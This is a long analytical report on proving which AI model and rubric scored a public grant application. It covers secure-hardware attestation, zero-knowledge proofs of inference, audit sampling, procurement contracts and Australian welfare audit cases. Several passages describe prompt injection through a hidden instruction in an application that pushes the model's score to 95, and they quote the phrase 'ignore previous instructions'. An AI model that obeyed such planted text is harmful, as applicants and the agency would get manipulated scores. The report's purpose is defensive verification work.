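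The protected software can't reliably keep count of its runs by itself. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, explain that the hardware protects a program only while it runs. After the power goes off, someone can replace the program's saved data with an older copy without the program detecting it. An official who dislikes a score of 67 could therefore restart the machine with a saved count from before the run. Some chips have counters that can't go down, which *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes as the usual defence. But the official could use a second machine with its own counter.

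The independent keeper of the manifest should therefore count the runs. It could issue tickets:

1. After the deadline, the keeper issues one signed ticket for each application, containing the hash from the applicant's receipt.
2. Before each run, the protected software sends the ticket to the keeper, which marks it as used. The software doesn't start the model until the keeper confirms this.
3. After the run, the software sends the hash of the bundle to the keeper and withholds the score from staff until the keeper confirms that it has recorded the hash.
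4. If a run fails, the keeper can issue a second ticket, but both tickets stay in the log with the reason for the failure.

Because of step 3, an official who interrupts a run doesn't know the score, so he can't use interruptions to avoid results he dislikes. The board can look up how many tickets the keeper issued for the applicant's proposal and ask about any beyond the first.

Alternatively, the agency could make every run on the same submission give the same result. The keeper would publish a random value after the deadline, and the software would hash it with each submission's hash to get the seed. If the model also runs in a tested deterministic mode, the official will get the same score however many times he repeats the run. This is probably the better solution for an agency that controls its own machines, though it should still log every run in case the deterministic mode fails.

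Keita and Homan acknowledge that their method can't detect runs outside the system that registers them. If the agency accepts only scores with a valid bundle, an official can't use the result of such a run directly. But with his own copy of the model, he could privately test several slightly different versions of the applicant's text and submit the one with the worst result for the single official run.

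### Cleaning the file before the protected run

He could do this because Bicakci's design cleans the file outside the protected area. If he deletes two pages about the applicant's method before the software hashes the cleaned text, the hash of the original file still matches her proposal, and the hash of the cleaned text matches what the model received. All five checks pass because none of them tests whether the cleaned text came from the original file.

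Bicakci expects the auditor to verify the cleaning separately. The board can run the declared conversion software on the applicant's original file and compare the hash of the result with the one in the bundle. This works only if the software always produces exactly the same text from the same file. If the conversion includes steps that nobody can repeat exactly, such as manual corrections, the board has to compare the stored text with the proposal instead.

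Moving the cleaning software into the protected area would let the chip measure it too. But programs that read PDFs are complicated and often have security flaws, so a malicious file could take control of one and reach the rubric or the model. The agency could instead use a second protected area that only converts files and passes on plain text. The board would then have to check two linked statements for each application. Bicakci lists linking evidence across several stages as future research.

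The cleaning software's report of suspicious passages will sometimes flag innocent applicants, such as someone who quotes "ignore previous instructions" in a proposal to study hidden instructions to models. Bicakci includes this report in the bundle but not in the formula for the signed contents. An agency that builds the system should add the report's hash to that formula, or someone could later alter the report undetected.

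Remote attestation doesn't protect against a hidden instruction that the cleaning software misses. The approved model would read the genuine submission with the approved rubric, follow the instruction and award 95 points, and the bundle would still be valid.

### Suppliers who will not let anyone measure the model

The agency can't get a measurement of the model unless the supplier runs it on suitable hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users currently can't check which model answered them. Anthropic has been developing mathematical proofs for this purpose. Pogorelec (2026) reports that they have an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

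Secrecy is a weak reason for a supplier to refuse hardware attestation. In the system Schnabl and colleagues built, the supplier sends its model encrypted, and only the hash becomes public. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would likewise lock a model to approved hardware, although its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

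Some suppliers of secret models have begun to use secure hardware. The Canadian company Cohere has offered it since September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that every answer comes with an attestation report and that Intel holds the approved values. He adds that it isn't entirely clear whether verification happens for each request or only at start-up. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with a small group of customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.

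These companies are selling privacy, so an agency shouldn't assume that their attestation reports also identify the model. A report that covers only the software that runs the model could be identical for two different models. The agency should require the supplier to include a hash of the model's parameters and to keep the reports until all appeals are over. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of attestations and code changes that let an auditor check later what ran on a given day, as an appeal board would need to do.

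If the supplier refuses, the agency can still protect its own part of the process. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 through an outside service and put only their own program in the protected area, so the chip measured the program that sent the requests but not the model that answered them. The same arrangement would settle most of the applicant's complaint, because she suspects the rubric, which the agency's own program puts into the prompt. The agency would have to rely on its contract and on statistical tests to establish which model answered.

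### Trust in the chip maker and the host

With secure hardware, the applicant has to trust the chip maker instead of the agency's computer staff. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge statements about any configuration. The maker may also run the checking service, as NVIDIA does for its own chips.

Bicakci suggests using hardware from several makers for important decisions. Schnabl and colleagues make a similar suggestion, so that people can choose which maker's evidence to trust, but they warn that secrets could leak from each additional machine. A language model may also produce different scores on different chips. If the score is 64 on one maker's chip and 66 on another's, the agency needs a rule, declared in advance, about which score counts.

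Attackers with physical access have defeated the protections on some of this hardware, so an organisation with no stake in the scores should host the machines, rather than the agency or the model supplier.

The public log gives some protection if someone discovers a flaw later. Someone who extracted a signing key next year could forge a bundle with this year's date, but the forgery wouldn't be in the log that the keeper dated this year. If a bundle was logged on time, the board would have to consider whether anyone could already have exploited the flaw when the agency scored the application.

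### From the score to the decision

The bundle covers only what the model produced. In Bicakci's design, a human panel makes the funding decision, and the agency records it separately. This is sensible, since the panel should be free to disagree with the model, but it means the bundle can't explain a later change to the score. If the applicant's bundle contains a score of 67 and her letter gives 61, the programme officer may have read the proposal and lowered the score for a good reason, or someone may have typed the wrong number.

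The agency can narrow this gap by including the bundle's hash in the decision record, along with any change to the score, the reason for the change and the time. The officer would sign the whole record, so nobody could later attach his decision to a different bundle. His screen should also check the bundle's signature and show him the output directly from it. Otherwise a colleague could give him a summary with a different score. None of this proves that he read the proposal, so the board would still need the reading times and the record of how often he changed scores.

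## Mathematical proof that the declared model was run

If someone steals a chip maker's signing keys, an appeal board can no longer rely on evidence from that maker's secure hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't depend on anyone's signature, is a file that lets the board check mathematically that a supplier carried out a computation correctly, without seeing the secret numbers used in it.

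### What the proof states

For a language model, the supplier proves this statement: "I know parameters w that match the published commitment c, and the output y is what the model with parameters w gives on the input x." In symbols, the supplier knows w and a random number r for which both of these hold:

c = Commit(w, r)

y = f(w, x)

Here f is the model's architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that uses the parameters. The input x contains the prompt, the rubric and the application. The board knows c, f, x and y, while w and r stay secret.

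*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest supplier can convince the board of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest supplier can't convince it of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge means the board learns nothing except that the statement is true.

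### From the model to the proof

1. The supplier commits to the parameters before the call opens, and the agency puts the commitment in its reference manifest.
2. Software translates the model into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is right.
3. The model scores the application, and the agency stores the input and output.
4. The supplier uses the parameters and the stored data to produce the proof.
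5. The board checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

The total of the applicant's marks makes a simple constraint. If she scored 67 under version 7 of the rubric, this equation must hold:

30 × 70 + 35 × 80 + 15 × 40 + 20 × 60 = 100 × 67

With the weights of version 6, the left side comes to 6,100 instead of 6,700, and the equation fails. A language model consists mostly of sums like this one, grouped into multiplications of large tables of numbers.

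A checker can test such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the supplier claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. The checker picks a column of random numbers, v, and tests whether

A(Bv) = Cv

Multiplying A by B takes a billion small multiplications when each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, but this test takes only three million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the supplier answers from committed tables that the checker never sees. For steps that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the supplier proves that each pair of input and result appears in a fixed table.

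The board can't pick random numbers during a run that took place two years earlier, so the supplier's software computes them by hashing the commitments and the claimed results. This prevents the supplier from choosing numbers that would hide an error. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this technique, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, to keep its proofs the same size however many layers the model has.

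### What the board receives

With FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, the board would download a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and then one proof per request, according to Pogorelec. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. The board wouldn't need a graphics chip or a copy of the model.

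The proof keeps the model's parameters secret but may reveal how they are arranged. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that their proofs reveal the general type of architecture. A supplier that treats its architecture as a trade secret might object to this more than an agency would expect.

The supplier could also keep part of the input secret. The applicant might not see the rubric but still receive a proof that the model read her proposal together with a rubric that matches the agency's commitment. This proof needs extra constraints to connect the rubric file to the tokens the model read. A proof for an appeal board doesn't need these constraints, because the board can read the rubric.

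### How fast proving has become

South and colleagues produced proofs for several kinds of model in early 2024. The largest by number of operations was a miniature language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Because each token needs a separate proof with this method, 1,000 tokens of marks and comments would have taken 32 days, unless many machines shared the work.

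Another system from 2024, zkLLM, handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured its proving time for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at 388 seconds. At one pass per token, proving the same 1,000 tokens would have taken four and a half days.

Much of the later gain in speed came from proving a whole text at once. A finished text contains every token the model saw before each choice, so a single pass can check all the choices together. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used this to prove a 512-token text by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 0.40 seconds per token, 767 times as fast as a leading system from 2025. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves the finished output instead of each step of writing it. It reached 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2 and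 86 with Gemma 3, a newer Google model, and verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

The fastest results on large models date from the second half of 2026. In August the company Attestable published figures for Gemma 4 31B, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines them. Anthropic released FlashProve in November and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

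| System | Parameters | Proving speed | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds per pass | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |

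The systems ran on different hardware and with texts of different lengths, so the table can't rank them precisely. FlashProve's code is public, but noze points out that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat its tests. An appeal board couldn't use a proof from a system like Attestable's, because nobody outside the company could tell the board what a successful check means.

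### What it would cost the grant agency

Suppose each assessment involves 12,000 tokens: 10,000 for a 15-page application, 1,000 for the prompt and rubric, and 1,000 for the marks and comments. If the systems kept their published speeds on texts of this length, one machine would need the following times:

| System | One appeal | 100 appeals | All 4,000 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailly and colleagues, with Gemma 3 | 2.3 hours | 10 days | 388 days |
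| Attestable | 4 minutes | 6 hours | 10 days |
| FlashProve | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 5 days |

FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model, but that commitment covers about 16 million requests. If a suitable machine rents for $3 an hour, proving the whole round would cost about $360, and proving 100 appeals would cost $9. Both sums are far less than the cost of an appeal hearing. A supplier would spend more on engineering to adapt the software to its own model than on the proofs.

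FlashProve requires the supplier to do 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A supplier would not multiply its computers by 72 to prove every answer it sells, but it could agree to prove a few hundred.

South and colleagues propose an approach they call "predict, then prove", in which the model produces its output at once and the proof follows later, perhaps only if someone challenges the output. This suits an appeal board much better than remote attestation, which the agency has to arrange before the run. The board can ask for a proof two years later if the supplier committed to the model in time and someone kept the parameters, the input and the output. The agency's contract should require the supplier to keep the parameters of retired models, and should state that failure to produce a proof counts against the supplier.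 It should also settle who pays, which South and colleagues leave open.

Proving only the appealed cases gives no assurance about the others. An auditor could therefore demand proofs for cases chosen at random after the round, when the supplier can no longer change its answers. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for 40 of the 4,000 applications, a random sample of 300 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Producing these 300 proofs with FlashProve would take about nine hours.

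*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster check. The supplier commits to all the intermediate results of a run, then reveals the values along a few random paths through the model. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, and the board receives about 3.4 megabytes. But the sampled paths could miss a small deviation, and the supplier has to reveal some of its parameters. The method would work best for checking thousands of cases from a supplier that could lose a contract if it is caught once. For a single contested refusal, the full proof is the better choice, even though it takes two minutes.

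### What the proof leaves out

A commitment fixes a set of parameters, but it can't show that they belong to the model the agency named. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, is careful to say that a reply came from "committed weights", another term for parameters. If the supplier committed to a cheaper model in March, all its proofs in September would still succeed. If the model's parameters are public, the independent keeper of the manifest can compute the commitment itself. If they are secret, the agency could have the supplier prove how the committed model scores on a set of old proposals, the use South and colleagues had in mind. Those scores would at least show that the model performs as well as the one the agency tested before buying.

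Many proof systems also round the model's numbers first, because language models normally calculate with fractions and proof systems work most easily with whole numbers. Attestable, for example, converts the numbers in its table multiplications to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from their own conversion, but the rounded model is still a different model and may give an application a different score.

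The agency should therefore declare the rounded version and use it for the original scoring too. If it scored applications with the ordinary version and later tried to prove the scores with the rounded one, a single word of difference between the two outputs could leave it unable to prove a score it had produced honestly. The declaration should also specify the rounding rule. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from the model's parameters alone, so it is the same for every application.

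When a model chooses its output partly at random, the proof shows that the model can give this output on this input, but not when or how often anyone ran it. In the earlier example, the applicant's score of 61 came up in 5 of 300 runs under version 7. An agency that had used version 6 could try different seeds under version 7 until it got a 61, which would take about 60 attempts, and then prove that run. If it had already sent her detailed comments, it would have to reproduce those as well, which is much harder. A seed from the independent keeper prevents this, as long as the proof covers the random choices made with it. Alternatively, the model can always choose the most probable token, which is the rule *DeepProve* proves.

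The proof also begins with the text the model received, so the board still needs the applicant's receipt and a check of the file conversion.

### When publishing the formula is enough

Proofs for simple calculations have taken little computing time for years. South and colleagues proved the result of a small regression, a weighted sum like those in many benefit formulas, in 0.1 seconds and verified the proof in 0.01 seconds. At that speed, a benefits office could produce proofs for 100,000 such decisions in under three hours.

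A claimant who knows that housing support equals her rent minus 30 percent of her income can check her award by hand. Publishing the formula also lets her judge whether it is sensible, which a proof of correct execution cannot show. In Arkansas, a valid proof would not have revealed the errors in the vendor's program.

A proof is useful for a simple formula when the calculation involves data that the claimant may not see. Suppose a housing office ranks 4,000 families by need and offers homes to the first 300. A family in place 412 can't check its rank without the other families' incomes and diagnoses. The office could commit to all the files and prove that it had applied the published formula to each one and sorted the results correctly. A proof could also help with fraud checks, if an agency has good reason to keep the criteria secret. For ordinary benefits, agencies should give claimants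 the formula itself, not just a proof.

### Whom the applicant has to trust

| | Secure hardware | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Possible for anyone who obtains the chip maker's keys | Requires a flaw in the mathematics, the setup or the verifier |
| Physical access to the machine | Can defeat the protection | Doesn't help to forge a proof |
| Time of the evidence | During the run | During the run or years later |
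| Extra computing | From almost none to about 40 percent | About 72 to 94 times, with FlashProve |
| What it can cover | Any program that runs in the protected area | Calculations that someone has translated into constraints |

NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it promises for the protected mode on its H100 chip, according to noze. With a mathematical proof, by contrast, a false statement will fail the check whether the agency, the supplier or a criminal owns the machine that computed it.

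The mathematics also depends on assumptions. The system that South and colleagues used starts from a setup file, and anyone who knew the secret numbers behind that file could forge proofs. The usual remedy is to have many people contribute to the file, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate. A powerful quantum computer could also break the system. Some newer systems avoid both problems.

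Mistakes in the software are probably the greater danger, because a faulty verifier might accept a false proof. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Pogorelec reports that the developers proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only the statements covered by their soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The developers don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so an independent expert has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs has had no such formal check, but an error there could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

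A board with one contested case can wait for the slow verifier. The agency could use secure hardware for all 4,000 assessments, since it costs little and also covers the software around the model. It could then ask for proofs in the appealed cases and the random sample. Those proofs would still be valid if researchers later found a flaw in the chips.

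## What auditors may inspect and how they test

The applicant who scored 61 can ask an appeal board to examine her own case, but the board will normally leave the other 3,999 alone. Several public bodies can examine the whole system without waiting for anyone to appeal. Their powers vary by country, but the usual pattern is this:

| Body | What it can demand | Must the agency obey? |
|---|---|---|
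| National audit office | Documents, data and answers from officials | No, it reports to parliament |
| Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies | Documents and answers, after a complaint or on the ombudsman's own initiative | No, but the ombudsman can publish the findings and take them to parliament |
| Data protection regulator in the EU | Any information it needs about the use of personal data, and access to premises and equipment | Yes, it can order changes or ban the processing |
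| Market regulator under the EU's AI Act | Documentation and data for high-risk systems, and source code under strict conditions | Yes, it can order the supplier to correct or withdraw the system |
| The agency's internal auditors | Whatever the head of the agency allows | No, management decides |

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) divides accountability into three phases: someone gets information, the agency has to explain itself, and the agency may face consequences. Audit offices and ombudsmen are strong in the first two phases and weak in the third. The two Australian agencies responsible for unlawful welfare cancellations accepted all seven of the national ombudsman's recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). But one of them, Services Australia, had earlier rejected an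 auditor's recommendations about bias in its performance figures, Government News reported in *Service Australia rejects auditor's anti-bias recommendations*.

The regulators can give orders, but they may not care which rubric an agency used. A data protection regulator could arguably treat an undeclared rubric as unfair use of the applicant's data. The market regulator will have little to enforce against benefits systems until the AI Act's duties for those systems begin in December 2027. It probably has no authority over the grant agency's system.

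### Rights against the supplier

The model that scored the applicant may have run on a supplier's computers, perhaps in another country. Even where the law lets an audit office demand documents from a private company, the office can't make the company keep a retired model or allow tests on it. The agency has to put both requirements in the contract before signing it.

Canada's federal government has made this a general rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, and it covers systems that only assist an official as well as those that decide alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists applications for permits and benefits among its examples. In the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must ensure that:

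- the department receives and safeguards every released version of the proprietary components
- the government can access and test the system, including all those versions, when a specific audit, investigation or court case requires it
- the government can authorise outsiders to do the reviewing

The duty to deliver every version is the most useful of these for an old case. If the department has its own copy of the model, it doesn't matter that the supplier has retired it. But the directive refers to "software components", and a supplier could argue that a model's parameters are data. Companies that sell access to a secret model over the internet would probably refuse to hand it over, however the directive is read. The Treasury Board updated the directive in summer 2025, according to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*.

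The European equivalent is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which public bodies can choose to include in their contracts. The clauses require the supplier to provide documentation that lets the agency or a third party assess whether the system complies with them. The supplier must also keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and then hand them over, which is an improvement on the AI Act's six months. Real-time access to the logs is optional, as is a clause requiring the supplier to disclose the source code and the reasons for choosing a particular model where the agency needs them to explain a decision.

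These clauses would allow a supplier to replace the model with another release halfway through the grant round. They define the AI system to include "any new versions thereof", and they require new documentation only after a "Substantial Modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. To prevent this, the agency would have to add its own manifest as an annex and make any departure from it a breach.

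The clauses also have a light version for systems that aren't high-risk, which the grant agency would probably use. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that only the high-risk version contains detailed audit provisions. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, expects most public purchases of AI to start from the light version, and worries that buyers who don't know the high-risk version will leave out protections such as audits.

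American federal agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), which applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. Contracts must include terms that let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, according to JD Supra. The terms must also cover testing before the award, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that a later memo, from December 2025, directs agencies to request enough documentation to assess how a vendor manages risk.

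Monitoring performance does not show which model ran. If a supplier switched to a cheaper model that did equally well on the agency's tests, the agency could monitor performance diligently and never notice the switch.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole US government, tried to go further in March 2026. Its draft clause would have made contractors disclose the AI systems they used, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The clause also covered how suppliers manage changes, and would have overridden their standard commercial terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). The agency extended the comment period at the industry's request and left the clause out of that spring's contract update (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). A second draft, from June, concerns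 the protection of government data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026), and was still a proposal in July.

Of the three, Canada's rule is the best starting point for an agency that expects appeals, and the European clause on logs would be a good addition to it.

### Drawing and testing a sample

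Once auditors have access, they can test the grant round like this:

1. They get the full list of cases from the independent keeper of the log, because a list from the agency could leave out awkward ones.
2. They draw cases with random numbers that the agency couldn't have predicted.
3. For each case, they compare the hashes in the record with the manifest in force that day, add up the marks again and check when the programme officer reviewed the file.
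4. They re-run the assessment, or check the stored answer against the model.
5. They trace each difference to its cause, then search all 4,000 records for the same cause.

The last step matters most when auditors find a discrepancy. If a record from the agency's second server contains the hash of rubric version 6, the auditors should examine everything that server handled.

The number of files they need depends on how common the fault is. If a share p of all cases is affected, a randomly chosen file is unaffected with probability 1 − p, and n files are all unaffected with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one affected file is therefore:

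1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of cases are affected, auditors who open 59 files have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected case. If 1 percent are affected, they need to open 299. These figures assume a very large pool of cases. In a round of 4,000 applications with 40 affected, 288 files are enough. If only four were affected, the auditors would have to open 2,108 files, more than half of the round, to have the same chance.

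At the other extreme, if someone loaded version 6 for the entire round, the first file will show it.

A clean sample doesn't prove that there were no substitutions. If all 299 sampled files are clean, the auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of cases were affected, but that could still mean more than 30 applicants. If two of the 299 files are affected, the auditors' best estimate is about 27 affected files in the round, but the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to nearly 100.

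Auditors also have to draw individual cases from the whole round, not batches. Suppose the agency scored 80 applications a day for 50 days and used the wrong rubric on one day. Auditors who pick ten days and read 30 files from each have only a 20 percent chance of choosing the bad day. If they draw 299 files from the whole round, they have an over 99 percent chance of including at least one of the 80 affected applications.

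The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every affected file they inspect. If they recognise only half, inspecting 299 files gives them a 78 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 percent of files, and they need to inspect 598 to get back to 95 percent.

A computer can compare the hashes in all 4,000 records within minutes, so auditors don't need to sample for that step. They sample for slow work, such as comparing the converted text with the original PDF or asking an officer why he changed a score. At two hours a file, checking 299 files would take one auditor about 15 weeks.

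The applicant can't rely on the audit to check her own case, because a sample of 299 has only a 7 percent chance of including it. The auditors can also examine complaint files, but they should keep them out of the random sample.

### Welfare cancellations after a change in the law

In Australia, people who receive unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so enter a "Penalty Zone", where they can lose their benefit after a third failure. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official records that there was none, the computer cancels the payment automatically.

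Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the government "must" cancel in such a case. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their benefits unlawfully before the employment department stopped these cancellations in July 2024.

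This departed from the declared procedure, since a statute is the most authoritative declaration. But the software did exactly what its designers had specified. If auditors had matched all 964 records to a manifest and re-run every case, they would have found no differences. They would have had to compare the manifest with the statute to catch the fault.

The agencies' own checks missed it for much the same reason. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, the instructions that programmers had derived from the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but its staff assumed that it supported the automatic cancellation.

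The problem could have been noticed before the law passed. Services Australia saw the draft in April 2021, asked what removing "must" would mean and described a meeting about it as "critically important". The department replied that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, not change them, and the agency raised no further concerns. The department's policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment.

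Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. It told the ombudsman in December. The consulting firm Deloitte completed a review in June 2025 but could not give assurance about the system's decisions in general.

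The ombudsman's guide for agencies recommends starting tests from the legislation and repeating them after every modification. An auditor could similarly list each "must" and "may" in the statute and find the step in the software or the staff manual that carries it out. For the grant agency, the auditor could compare the call for applications with the rubric and the prompt.

### Errors in the Australian age pension

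The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026) covers a much larger programme, which has 2.67 million recipients and costs A$62 billion a year. Services Australia estimates its errors by reviewing the circumstances of a sample of pensioners and recalculating their payments. Over three years it reviewed 10,764 people and found that about 30 percent had received the wrong amount. Most of the errors must have been fairly small, because only 3 percent of the money was paid incorrectly.

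Applied to the whole programme, that comes to about A$5 billion, of which A$3.67 billion was overpaid and A$1.33 billion underpaid. The Australian National Audit Office gives a range of A$4.31 billion to A$5.68 billion, which it gets by adding up the yearly lower limits and the yearly upper limits separately. If the yearly samples are independent, their errors partly cancel, so the range should be narrower, roughly A$4.6 billion to A$5.4 billion.

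The biggest causes were assets and income from investments that pensioners hadn't declared or had declared wrongly, or that the agency had assessed wrongly. A correct program will give a wrong pension if its input is wrong, so much of the A$5 billion isn't evidence that the computer departed from its rules. The auditors criticised the procedure itself for relying mainly on what applicants declare, even though the agency could get property and vehicle records from state authorities.

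They also describe an actual departure from the declared procedure. When some people moved to the age pension from another benefit, the system left their superannuation (private retirement savings) out of the means test. The fault probably began with a software update in June 2010. Services Australia thought it had fixed the fault in December 2019, but new cases kept appearing, and it lasted until December 2022. It affected 175,032 pensioners.

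The sample reviews never found the error in those twelve years, and the agency learned of it from individual incidents. In the years the audit covers, the agency reviewed at least 3,311 pensioners annually. If the earlier samples were as large, and only one pensioner in a thousand was affected at any time, each year's sample had a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected pensioner. The reviewers probably examined affected files and missed the error. Services Australia's own review of the incident supports this explanation. It found that staff learn to trust the system's calculations and get little training in doing them by hand.

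An outside auditor would have had trouble too. The system is more than 40 years old, and Services Australia told the auditors that its rules for the age pension exist only in the source code. An auditor can therefore compare the code only with the law. In an earlier audit of welfare payments, the auditors tried to reproduce the agency's figures on how quickly it had processed claims, a count of days that should come out the same every time. Government News reports that they could replicate only 72.6 percent of the results, despite using the same business rules.

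The agencies' own checks offered little reassurance. In its annual statements for the three years, Services Australia assured the responsible department that it had tested payments on schedule, but the Australian National Audit Office found no post-payment testing of age pensions in 2023–24. The veterans' department, which handles a few thousand of these pensions, checked two of its 178 completed claims in one half-year, found both correct and reported a score of 100 percent. Across three years, 29 of the 76 claims it checked were wrong. At that error rate, two randomly chosen claims would both be correct about 38 percent of the time.

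### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used. The auditors chose the algorithms themselves and compared each with a checklist covering management, data, privacy, security and ethics. Only three met all the court's basic requirements, and the other six had weaknesses that created risks ranging from biased results to unauthorised access.

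These were mostly faults in the controls around an algorithm. Poor access control means someone could have changed the rules without permission, but it doesn't show that anyone did. To find out, the auditors would also have had to test individual cases.

The court followed up in 2024 with a survey of AI across central government. It counted 433 systems. Only 5 percent were in the public register, and agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half. An auditor who chose systems from the register would have missed nearly all of them.

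### Skills, access and delay

An auditor checking the grant round needs to understand the funding rules, statistics and language models, and few people know all three. Canada's directive sensibly deals with this by letting the government bring in outsiders. Internal auditors know the agency best and can warn of problems early, but management may not act on their warnings. In 2019, internal auditors warned that Services Australia had no reliable way to detect errors in the existing age pension system. In 2024, they told the agency to finish assessing the risks of its older automated processes. The agency agreed to do so by the end of that year but had not finished by May 2025.

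The power to demand documents also helps little if the agency kept no records. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked how Services Australia had concluded that the change from "must" to "may" would not affect its work, the agency could not produce a record of its reasoning. Anderson's *Public Statement Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation* reminded people who wanted details that these investigations take place in private, so the public may have to wait to learn what an ombudsman finds.

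The longest delays come before an audit starts. The ombudsman's first report on the cancellations appeared more than three years after they became unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), covered remedies for the people affected and appeared in December 2025. The age pension audit cost about A$928,000 and appeared 19 months after the period it examined. By the time a similar audit of the grant round was published, the agency would have spent the money, and most applicants would have missed the deadline to appeal.

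Much smaller checks during the round would help them more. On the first day, an auditor could catch a wrong rubric loaded for everyone by comparing one record with the manifest and the announced policy. Before the agency sends any letters, the auditor could test 59 random files in full, which takes about three weeks at two hours each. If the agency has scored one application in twenty with version 6, the auditor will very probably detect it while the agency can still rescore those applications.

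## How an applicant finds out what was run

An applicant may learn from an audit that the agency scored some applications with last year's rubric, but not whether hers was one of them. Her refusal letter gives a score of 61 and a few comments, and she has 30 days to appeal. To find out, she or the appeal board needs the text the model received, the rubric that went with it, and the complete output with her four marks. Some laws entitle her to part of this, while others entitle her only to a description of how the agency assesses people, which doesn't show whether the agency followed it in her case.

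### What the letter must disclose

The applicant knows that a language model scored her proposal because the agency announced it beforehand, but someone who loses a benefit may not know that software was involved. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, argue that more technical checks become useful only once the public knows that a government system exists, what it is for and what data it relies on. They found that these basic facts are too often hidden.

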